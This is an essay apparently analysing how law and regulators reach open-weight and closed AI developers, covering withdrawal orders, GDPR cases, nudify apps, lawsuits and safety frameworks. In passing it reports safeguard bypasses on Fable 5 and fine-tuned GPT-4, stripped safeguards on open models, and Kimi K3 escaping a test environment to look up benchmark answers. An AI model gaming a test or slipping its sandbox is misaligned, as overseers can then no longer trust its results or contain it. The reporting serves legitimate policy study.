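Suppose a well-staffed regulator discovers that a model helps amateurs break into hospital networks, identifies the developer and wins an order to withdraw the model. The effect of the order still depends on who holds the weights.

### One order, two models

A developer can withdraw a closed model by turning it off on its own servers and telling the cloud companies that sell access under licence to do the same. Versions that customers fine-tuned through the developer's service also stop working, because they run on the same servers. Anthropic cut off two models this way in June 2026. A regulator can ask for less than a full shutdown, such as blocking one country or one kind of request. But a competitor that has already distilled the model keeps the result, whatever the regulator orders the developer to do.

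Once a model's weights are public, the publisher can do little more than delete its own download page. People who already have the model can keep using it, because their copies run without contacting the publisher. Some will have compressed it to fit a smaller machine, merged it with another model or stripped out its safeguards, then uploaded the result under a new name. It's unclear whether an order against the original covers these versions, and many of their authors use pseudonyms. Sites in other countries may also carry copies. The publisher can release a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one won't install it.

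A stricter order wouldn't help much. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) points out that duties to monitor or control a model fit open-weight developers badly, because they can't see or control what others do with it. Even if a law requires the model to watermark its output, users can often remove the watermarking.

How much an order to delete released weights helps depends on the harm. Suppose 100,000 people have a copy and the order somehow eliminates 99% of the copies. That would greatly reduce a harm that grows with the number of users, such as petty fraud. But the remaining 1,000 copies may be enough for a harm that takes only one competent attacker, and any of their owners can upload the model again.

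Open weights make it easier for regulators to find out what a model can do, because they can download it without asking anyone. By contrast, the EU's AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. But regulators have a harder time finding out what people are doing with an open model.

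### Where the law can still act

Most people who use an open-weight model depend on some company to supply it, run it or sell them something built on it. An order can target those companies.

| Point of control | What an order can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher, before release | Delay the release, or require tests and changes | Stolen or leaked weights |
| Hosting site | Remove the files and known variants | Copies on other sites and on people's computers |
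| Cloud provider | Stop selling the model as a service | Customers who rent servers and load the model themselves |
| App store | Remove an app | The app's website, and the weights |
| Payment firm | Cut off a seller's income | Free tools and cryptocurrency |
| Business user | Forbid or restrict use of the model | Private individuals and criminals |

The publisher is the best target, provided the regulator acts before the weights are released. In June 2024 Ireland's data protection authority got Meta to pause its plans to train language models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. The pause lasted nearly a year, and Meta changed its plans substantially before it went ahead, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models at the time, and a pause would have been useless once it had released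 a model trained on those posts. The dispute was about privacy rather than safety, though, and Meta was an unusually easy target for the Irish authority because its European headquarters is in Dublin.

Once a model's weights are released, regulators can still target the sites that host them and the cloud companies that run them. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that an American ban on a dangerous open model could work because people would have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng's opposing view that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. He replies that people make the same objection to gun bans, which he says work.

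Of the comparisons MacCarthy mentions, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images are much closer to AI models than guns are, because nobody can copy a gun for free. Enforcement has pushed both off mainstream sites without getting rid of either. MacCarthy seems to expect a similar result for AI models, since he writes that a ban would drive them underground and make them unattractive to ordinary companies. He concedes that American law can't easily reach foreign facilities, and some of those already exist. *The Chinese-Western divide in AI* (Blankvoort, 2025) describes two Chinese sites, ModelScope and WiseModel, that compete with Hugging Face.

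Controlling released models through cloud companies works better the larger the model is. Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few people own that much hardware, so most users have to rent it. The original Stable Diffusion, an image generator with about a billion parameters, needs around 2 gigabytes for its weights and runs on a gaming computer, so an order to cloud companies wouldn't affect someone who uses it at home.

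A cloud company that sells access to Kimi K3 as a ready-made service knows which model it is running, but one that rents out bare servers generally doesn't look at what its customers load onto them. The order would therefore quickly stop companies from selling Kimi K3 as a service, but it would stop customers from running the model on rented servers only if the cloud companies started checking.

Business users have known addresses and assets, and the EU can sometimes hold them to a foreign developer's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its model's distribution, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU counts as the model's provider. A Chinese laboratory can therefore avoid these duties by staying out of Europe, but they then fall on European companies that sell products built on its model.

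### ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has acted against both a closed developer and one that publishes its weights. In March 2023, after a data breach at ChatGPT, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data. Within weeks, and before the Garante had fined it, OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way for people to opt out of training on their data, and an age check. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits the ban with these changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

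In December 2024, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reported that this was the first fine for generative AI under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. The Garante had concluded that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, failed to notify the regulator of a breach, and had no system for checking users' ages. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

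A Rome court annulled the fine and the campaign on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with its main European office in one country generally answers to that country's authority for data processing that affects several countries. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its main European office on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante had opened its case.

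The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. The judge ruled that it could do so only if it had already made its final decision when the office was recognised. The Garante didn't decide until November, so it should have sent the file to Dublin. The judge therefore didn't need to consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) calls the result a procedural defeat that amounts, in practice, to a defeat on the merits.

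It was also the only final decision any European data protection authority had made about ChatGPT's launch. Spain, France, Poland and several German states had opened investigations in 2023, but none had published a decision by the time of the ruling.

DeepSeek had denied that European law applied to it, and the Garante's January 2025 ban was still in force in March 2026.

| | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
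|---|---|---|
| Company's response | Changed ChatGPT within weeks | Denied that the law applied |
| Service in Italy | Suspended in 2023, then restored | App blocked from January 2025 |
| Fine | €15 million, annulled in 2026 | None |
| Access to the model by other routes | Only if OpenAI allows it | Free download, or through companies such as Microsoft |

The most likely explanation for why OpenAI cooperated and DeepSeek refused is that OpenAI wanted to keep its European customers and DeepSeek didn't much care. Open weights don't explain their different responses, because DeepSeek controlled its app as completely as OpenAI controlled ChatGPT and could have written a new privacy notice just as easily. Having a recognised European office doesn't explain OpenAI's cooperation either, since it didn't get one until the following year.

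People in Italy could still use DeepSeek's model after the ban because its weights had been released, but the ban was about privacy. *DeepSeek*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the main faults in the app's privacy policy, such as storing users' data in China and never mentioning the GDPR. Someone who runs the model at home sends DeepSeek no data, and a company that uses it through Microsoft's cloud sends its data to Microsoft. The ban therefore dealt with much of the privacy problem, even though the weights stayed online. If the Garante had been worried that the model would explain how to make a weapon, blocking the app would have done very little.

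OpenAI's Irish office protected it from the Garante. A company with no European office, such as DeepSeek, has no such protection, so the authority of every EU country can pursue it separately. DeepSeek is therefore more exposed than OpenAI on paper, but that matters little if no regulator can collect a fine. *Free, Open, and Untouchable* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) reports that Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition, has refused to pay about €100 million in fines from five European regulators. Clearview keeps its software private, but the regulators can't collect because it has no assets in Europe to seize.

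The EU AI Act tries to avoid this by requiring foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. It exempts publishers of open-source models unless the model poses systemic risk.

### What Chinese developers disclose

Cerqueira Da Costa reports that about 97% of Chinese open-source models have permissive licences and 88% are accessible in the EU, but only 12% disclose basic information about their training data. The article doesn't name a study behind these figures or describe a sample or method, so it's unclear how many models were counted, which ones they were, or what qualified as "basic" information.

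Even if the figures are right, they don't show that 88% of Chinese open models break the law. Cerqueira Da Costa treats missing training data as a failure to meet the EU's definition of open source. But the definition quoted by CSIS requires a free licence and public information about the model's weights, architecture and use, and doesn't mention training data. Publishing a training-data summary is a separate duty that doesn't yet apply to models from before August 2025.

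AIAL, a research group in Dublin, searched for providers' public summaries as the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL reports finding a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. It names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei among the others that had recently released models. The summaries were very hard to find, so AIAL may have missed some, but it's unlikely to have missed summaries from most Chinese providers.

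American and European developers published more, though not much of it was useful. AIAL gave most of the summaries a C for transparency and a C− to D for usefulness. No provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the official template calls for them. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

MiniMax is also one of the few Chinese developers that American companies have sued, over a video app it offers to consumers abroad. This fits the idea that developers comply where they have customers to lose, though one company can't prove it.

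Blankvoort, who writes for an independent index of how open AI models really are, calls the openness of the main Chinese start-ups "rather disappointing". That fits the low disclosure figure, but Blankvoort gives no percentages to confirm it.

### Developers who modify other people's models

A small developer can be hard to reach even if it has never released any model weights. The largest group of small developers is the people and companies that modify other developers' models. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) put the number of these developers in the thousands. They cite a count of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of which seem to be modified versions of earlier ones. As evidence that the group can grow quickly, they report that Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models went from over 1,000 client organisations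 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year.

Some of these developers remove a model's safeguards on purpose. Others weaken them by accident, because fine-tuning a model even on harmless data can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards of closed models too. In one experiment that Williams and colleagues describe, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 follow harmful instructions, and disguised what they were doing. But unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, OpenAI can shut down a customer's version once it finds out.

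Downstream developers can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues report a study by Davidson and colleagues of techniques for improving a model after its main training. For most of the techniques, getting the same benchmark improvement from more training would have taken over five times as much compute, and for many it would have taken over 20 times as much. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

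Apply those figures to DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A fivefold gain would make it perform like a model trained with

5 × (3.3 × 10^24) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

which is above the EU's line for systemic risk. If 1% of the cost means about 1% of the compute, the modifier would have used 3.3 × 10^22. To count as a provider under the Commission's one-third test, it would have had to use about 1.1 × 10^24, or 33 times as much. Neither DeepSeek nor the modifier has crossed a threshold, yet the resulting model performs like one that has.

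That overstates the danger somewhat. The gains are often limited to one kind of task, and danger doesn't rise in proportion to benchmark scores. A narrow gain may still be dangerous, though, if the task is finding security flaws. The Commission could designate the improved model, but it would first have to notice it among hundreds of thousands of others.

Small developers' public statements about their legal duties wouldn't help a regulator much. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined how publishers on Hugging Face refer to the EU AI Act. Those who mention it often write only a couple of sentences, claiming to comply or saying that compliance is up to the user, without explaining how. The paper suggests that many others rely on the open-source exemption, perhaps wrongly. The exemption requires public information about the model, and earlier research had found that fewer than half of the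 models on the site had a model card, the standard page of documentation.

It's unclear how much harm modified models have done. Williams and colleagues found confirmed cases "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it's hard to prove that a particular modification led to a particular harm. Their clearest example is modified versions of Stable Diffusion, which people have used to make more realistic deepfakes. They also explain that lawmakers have mostly left these developers alone because there are too many of them, they range from hobbyists to multinationals, most do useful work, and a modifier may not know enough about the underlying model to judge its risks.

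### Apps that make sexual images

Apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes are the best test of whether the law can reach small operators, because the harm is plain, few people defend the apps, and many are built on open image models.

Regulators and victims have had some success. San Francisco's lawsuit drove ten of these sites offline or out of California within ten months. In October 2025 the Garante blocked Clothoff, one of the best-known apps, run by a company in the British Virgin Islands. A teenager in New Jersey sued the same company that month, and her lawyers first had to work out how to serve the court papers.

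Pressure on suppliers can work faster. MrDeepFakes, a large site for fake pornography, closed in May 2025 and said that a critical service provider had cut it off. The same month, Civitai, a site where people share modified image models, banned models made to imitate real people after its card processor objected, though no court had ordered the ban. Payment firms can be blunt regulators because they answer to nobody when they drop lawful businesses, but they can act without knowing where an operator lives.

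Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban, added by the Digital Omnibus, has no compute or revenue threshold. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but the cap for small firms is the lower of the two, so a site with €500,000 in turnover would pay at most €35,000. Losing its host or app-store listing would be much worse for such an operator than the fine.

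Williams and colleagues note that Britain's Crime and Policing Bill includes an offence for AI models optimised to make child sexual abuse images. The police could then act against a person who has such a model without finding a company behind it.

### Immunity, delay or cost

A site that sells fake nudes can't hide completely, because it needs customers. They have to be able to find it and pay it, and so can the authorities. What it can do is come back under another name. If it takes the authorities *C* days to close a site and the operator *R* days to open a new one, the operator is in business for this share of the time:

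**C ÷ (C + R)**

Suppose an operator needs a week to replace a site that has been closed. If closing each site takes ten months, the operator is online about 98% of the time. If a host or payment firm acts within a day of each complaint, that falls to about 13%. These operators aren't immune, but slow enforcement hardly inconveniences them. A faster procedure would reduce their time online, which a bigger fine wouldn't do.

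The EU can shut a foreign laboratory out of app stores and stop European companies from selling products based on its models. A laboratory that doesn't want European customers may be immune from fines while it keeps its staff and money outside Europe, but it would lose that immunity if it expanded there.

An order against a model has almost no effect on someone who runs a downloaded copy on their own computer. Other laws still apply, so hacking a hospital is a crime whatever software the hacker used, and police have other ways to trace hackers. But this enforcement begins after the attack, so it does little about harms that nobody can compensate for or undo.

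Control over the clouds can limit use of the largest open models for a while, because few people can run them privately. How long this lasts depends on how quickly the hardware requirement shrinks. If the memory needed to match Kimi K3's abilities halved each year, the number of chips required would fall from 18 to nine after one year and to two after four. By then a hobbyist could own the machine, and an order to the cloud companies would not affect it.

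## What legal exposure changes inside large developers

The largest developers can't reopen under another name after a court order, so they do face legal pressure. It is harder to tell whether that pressure makes them more careful, because they change their products all the time, and a change that comes after a lawsuit may already have been in progress.

### Ten minutes of revenue

Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of $50 billion. The figure gives a sense of scale, but it is a rate rather than a year's actual revenue, since OpenAI adds projected customer usage to its subscription income.

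| Sanction | Amount | Time OpenAI needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's maximum for one violation | $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
| EU maximum of 3%, at the current rate | $1.5 billion | 11 days |
| A settlement the size of Anthropic's | $1.5 billion | 11 days |
| Losing a new model for 19 days | $260 million | 2 days |
| Losing a new model for six months | $2.5 billion | 18 days |

The last two rows assume that a new model adds 10% to revenue, or $5 billion a year, so delaying its release by a week for extra safety testing would cost about $96 million. A company that cared only about money would not wait a week to avoid one SB 53 penalty, even if it were certain to be caught. It would wait if the testing cut the chance of the maximum EU fine by more than 6.4 percentage points, or the chance of losing the model for six months by more than 3.8 points.

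The EU fine is smaller in practice than in the table. The Commission calculates the maximum from the previous year's turnover, and OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine in 2026 would be around $390 million. The testing would have to cut the chance of that fine by 25 percentage points.

A $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books is large enough to change how a company gets its training data, but it gives the company no reason to test its models for longer.

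The last of the four, losing permission to release a model, seems the most likely to change how a developer handles safety. Anthropic's generally available model, Fable 5, was offline from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and the company couldn't have known on the first day that it would get the model back in under three weeks. The order took effect at once, with no trial to delay it, and rivals could sign up Anthropic's customers in the meantime.

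Investors' reactions can add to any of these sums, so a company that needs their money may fear a public accusation more than the fine attached to it. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so a 1% fall in its share price would cost its shareholders $15 billion, ten times the book settlement. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter and was reportedly struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, according to Landymore.

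### After the lawsuits over deaths

Character.AI announced extra protections for minors in October 2024, the week Megan Garcia sued the company, and a separate model for teenagers that December. It still let minors hold open-ended conversations with its characters until November 2025, 13 months after the suit.

By then, more families had sued. The FTC had ordered the company to answer questions in September 2025, California had passed a law on companion chatbots in October, and senators had introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors the day before Character.AI announced its decision. The company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. Minors were also a small part of its business, reportedly less than a tenth of its users. So the first lawsuit probably led to the early protections, but a year passed without a ban, and nobody outside the company can say which of the later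 pressures led to it.

OpenAI moved faster. On 26 August 2025, the day the Raine family sued, it said it would introduce parental controls, and these went live on 29 September. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, and get an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress. The alert closely matches the family's complaint, which makes it less likely that the timing was a coincidence.

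But OpenAI may have started work on the controls before the suit, and it was under other pressure. On 5 September the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to the company about the safety of young users. They were also reviewing its restructuring plan, which they could delay and which OpenAI badly wanted to carry out.

By comparison, Meta announced parental controls for its own AI characters in October 2025, though it faced no comparable suit over a death. It did have an FTC order, and journalists had published its permissive internal rules on what chatbots could say to children. This suggests that a company can make much the same change without a lawsuit. My best reading of the dates is that the suits brought the changes forward and influenced what they covered, but public and official attention would have produced some of them anyway.

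### Safety frameworks under SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

The idea of publishing a safety framework predates the law. Anthropic and OpenAI each published their first in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including these five, promised to publish one.

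Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) also made the promise in Seoul, but in July 2026 the index was still urging both to publish a full framework. Neither is a large American developer, and the EU couldn't yet fine anyone when the index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. This is decent evidence that legal duties make companies keep a promise they have already made, though the five American companies also had more staff to write the documents.

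The frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta loosened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model came close to certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to weaken before governments have a lasting replacement.

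Competition explains this retreat better than SB 53 does. Some of the companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do, and OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law. SB 53 might still have contributed, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework and can lower that risk by promising less. But a $1 million penalty gives a large developer little reason to rewrite a policy.

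### Releases delayed for the government

The clearest case of legal pressure changing a developer's behavior came in June 2026, when a government order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

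Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests, to block this technique. It succeeds more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The company promised the government early access to powerful models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that the Commerce Secretary presented the lifting of the controls as an exchange for a set of security commitments.

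Anthropic might have fixed the bypass anyway, but it is unlikely to have done so on those terms or in those two weeks. The fix may not have made anyone much safer. All eight of the other models Anthropic tested completed the exploit task, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, which an attacker blocked by the new classifier could have downloaded instead. Anthropic had an obvious interest in concluding that the fix did little. But Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and also saw no factual basis for the government's action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

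Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers approved by the administration. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, describes a request to approve access customer by customer. The executive order of June 2026 had set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days but gave the government no power to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two models overnight, which makes a voluntary request harder to refuse.

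OpenAI objected to making this process the long-term default. It also gave its own reason for a phased release: the model might pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools. It would probably have released the model in stages anyway, but it would not have let officials choose the customers.

### Grades for nine companies

If legal exposure makes developers careful, the most exposed developers should have better safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's index allows a rough check. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents and a survey of the companies. The experts graded against absolute standards and chose their own weights. The institute then averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

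| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | F | F |
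| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F |

The five American companies, which face the state laws and most of the lawsuits, average 1.78, while the three Chinese companies and Mistral average 0.64. That gap fits the hypothesis, but several other explanations could also account for it. The American companies are richer, and people worried about AI risk founded or joined some of them years before any of these laws existed.

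xAI is the interesting case. It has plenty of legal trouble and no sign of a strong safety culture: the index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Its overall score is below those of Z.ai and Alibaba. Yet it does better than both in risk assessment and in safety frameworks, the two domains where SB 53 requires documents. The gaps are small, and it's only one company. Still, this is what one would expect if the law got paperwork out of a reluctant developer without changing much else.

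Changes in the grades over time offer less support for the law. SB 53 took effect between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions. Of the five American companies, only Meta's grade rose, while OpenAI's and xAI's fell. Among the three Chinese companies, two grades fell and none rose. The companies the law covers showed no general improvement, though five months may be too short for a law to work.

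The panel relied heavily on published material, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would score badly. Duties to publish therefore raise a company's score even if its conduct stays the same. The Future of Life Institute is also an interested party because it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026.

### Moonshot removes the hacking data

Moonshot, a developer with little exposure in American or European courts, took one of the more concrete precautions of 2026. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding. The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

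*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

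The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. So Moonshot still released a far better hacking tool than its previous model. NIST, the US standards agency, had already found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June.

How much of a precaution this was depends on the comparison. Without the cuts, Moonshot's open model would have beaten DeepSeek's, which attackers could already download, on Moonshot's own test. The cuts kept it below that level, in line with Moonshot's stated aim. Removing the data also suits an open model better than training it to refuse, because users can strip out refusals but would need their own data to teach the model the missing skills.

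Although Moonshot was nearly out of reach of a Californian jury, it had other reasons to be careful and a great deal to fear from the Chinese and US governments. A week earlier, China had proposed controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities. In July, the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers.

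The Chinese proposal is unlikely to be the main cause, though, because Moonshot would have had to decide on the cuts before or during training, probably well before the draft came out. It may have known about the draft in advance. In either case, it acted without a lawsuit, an American state law or an EU fine.

### Saying less

Legal pressure can also make developers behave worse, most obviously by discouraging disclosures that could be used against them in court. In February 2023, Meta's paper on the first LLaMA model named Books3 as part of the training data. Authors cited that disclosure when they sued Meta in July. Later that month, the Llama 2 paper said only that the data came from publicly available sources. Meta had probably finished most of the paper before the suit, but other copyright suits were already under way. Competition could instead explain the vaguer description. OpenAI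 had cited it in March 2023 when declining to describe GPT-4's training data.

Something similar may be happening with dangerous capabilities. Anthropic warned in the spring of 2026 that Mythos was good at finding software flaws. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, later blamed that warning for alarming Washington. A rival with a similar finding could conclude that publishing it would bring the same blame.

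So far, the largest developers don't seem to have drawn that conclusion. In the safety index, information sharing is the best domain for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with grades of B+, B- and B-, and Anthropic responded to its troubles in June by paying more attention to outside reports of bypasses. These developers are secretive mainly about training data, as the lawsuits would lead one to expect, because a list of books is worth billions to claimants, much more than a table of safety tests.

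Governments are responsible for some of the secrecy. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies", while *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that officials wanted to secure US systems first. The White House also hasn't published its testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

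Mandatory incident reports are the usual response, and their effect depends partly on whether they are confidential. Suppose an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lawsuits if it became public, and hiding it would add a $1 million penalty if anyone found out. If every report is public, reporting costs $20 million, so a developer that considers only money will hide the incident unless the chance of discovery is above 95%. If reports are confidential and only one in ten leaks, reporting costs $2 million on average, and a 10% chance of discovery is enough to make the developer report. California's confidential reports therefore give developers much more reason to report than public ones would, but victims and researchers may never hear of the incident.

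Whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees will use these protections only if they trust them. The index gives Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have no public whistleblowing policy.

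### Suing over the wrong things

Plaintiffs' lawyers sue over copied books and individual deaths because they can prove those harms. A company that follows its own lawyers' priorities might then neglect an unlikely catastrophe. Nobody outside the developers knows how they divide their staff between the harms that bring lawsuits and the risk of catastrophe, so the evidence is indirect.

The safety index grades current harms and existential safety separately. The gap between the two grades is no wider at the companies that lawyers sue most, although it should be if lawsuits pulled attention towards current harms. Converted to points, the gap averages about 0.8 at the five American companies and 1.0 at the other four. The test is crude, since several companies have an F for existential safety and can't go lower. But DeepSeek and Alibaba also neglect existential risk, and pressure from American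 juries doesn't explain why.

Anthropic's new classifier is better evidence for the worry. Anthropic spent part of two weeks on a technique that, the company says, exposed only routine defensive work. The pressure came from a regulator and concerned cyberattacks, which are as severe a risk as any the law now addresses. So an official reacting to the latest alarming report can misdirect a developer's effort as easily as a plaintiff's lawyer can.

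Frontier-AI statutes partly offset the effect of the lawsuits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that these statutes cover only the most severe harms and that only attorneys general can enforce them. But a company's lawyers will still spend more time on the lawsuits over books, where $1.5 billion is at stake, compared with $1 million under the statutes.

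### Fewer open models

In July 2024 Meta said it wouldn't release its image-capable Llama models in the EU, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulators. This is the most direct evidence that legal exposure reduces open releases, because the company gave the law as its reason. But Meta was campaigning for looser European rules, so it had a motive to exaggerate. The dispute was also mostly about privacy. A month earlier, the Irish privacy regulator had got Meta to pause training on Europeans' posts.

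In August 2025, OpenAI faced more copyright suits than any other AI company, yet it published the weights of two language models, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. It would have been unlikely to do so if legal exposure were the main reason developers keep models closed. Most closed models are closed because selling access to a leading model is more profitable than publishing its weights.

Fewer open releases wouldn't always be bad for safety. If a model could help with serious attacks, a law that makes its developer hesitate before publishing the weights is working as intended. Fewer releases would hurt researchers and small companies that need harmless open models, but that is a stronger argument for clear rules than for weak ones.

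### Rules that suit incumbents

The three state laws excuse smaller companies from the expensive duties, so they don't fit the traditional suspicion that big companies welcome regulation because it hurts small competitors more. That suspicion makes sense when everyone has the same duties. A compliance programme that costs $5 million a year takes 0.01% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, and 10% at a company with $50 million.

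The nearly identical laws also suit the incumbents as a foundation for a de facto national standard, and MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed them for that purpose. Such a standard would give OpenAI one set of duties, low penalties and no private lawsuits under the statutes, and it would make stricter laws elsewhere look unnecessary. Anthropic has circulated a federal bill of its own and also wants strong rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Both positions could be sincere, but a company that expects regulation anyway has reason to support a version it finds acceptable.

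The companies don't always get the weakest version of a law. Illinois brought back the annual audit that lobbying had helped to remove in California. An audit helps only if the developer can't control it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that developers now have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. They propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that a separate body supervise the auditors.

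Experts in this field are scarce, and they change jobs. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, one has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works at the California office that receives the incident reports. This means the companies can hire those who know the rules best while California is still working out which developers to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. These moves don't imply that anyone slanted the guide, and a regulator needs people who understand the technology.

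## Whether capability and risk move to less exposed developers

Even if the law makes every large developer more careful, nobody is safer if users and dangerous abilities move to developers the law barely reaches. Criminologists call this displacement, as when extra police on one street send burglars to the next.

Open-weight models would improve and gain users even if no one sued AI developers, so their growth alone isn't evidence of displacement. Estimating the law's effect first requires knowing how far behind these models are, who uses them and why.

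### How far behind open models are

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it with the Progress Index, a score that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. For each open model, the lag runs from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public.

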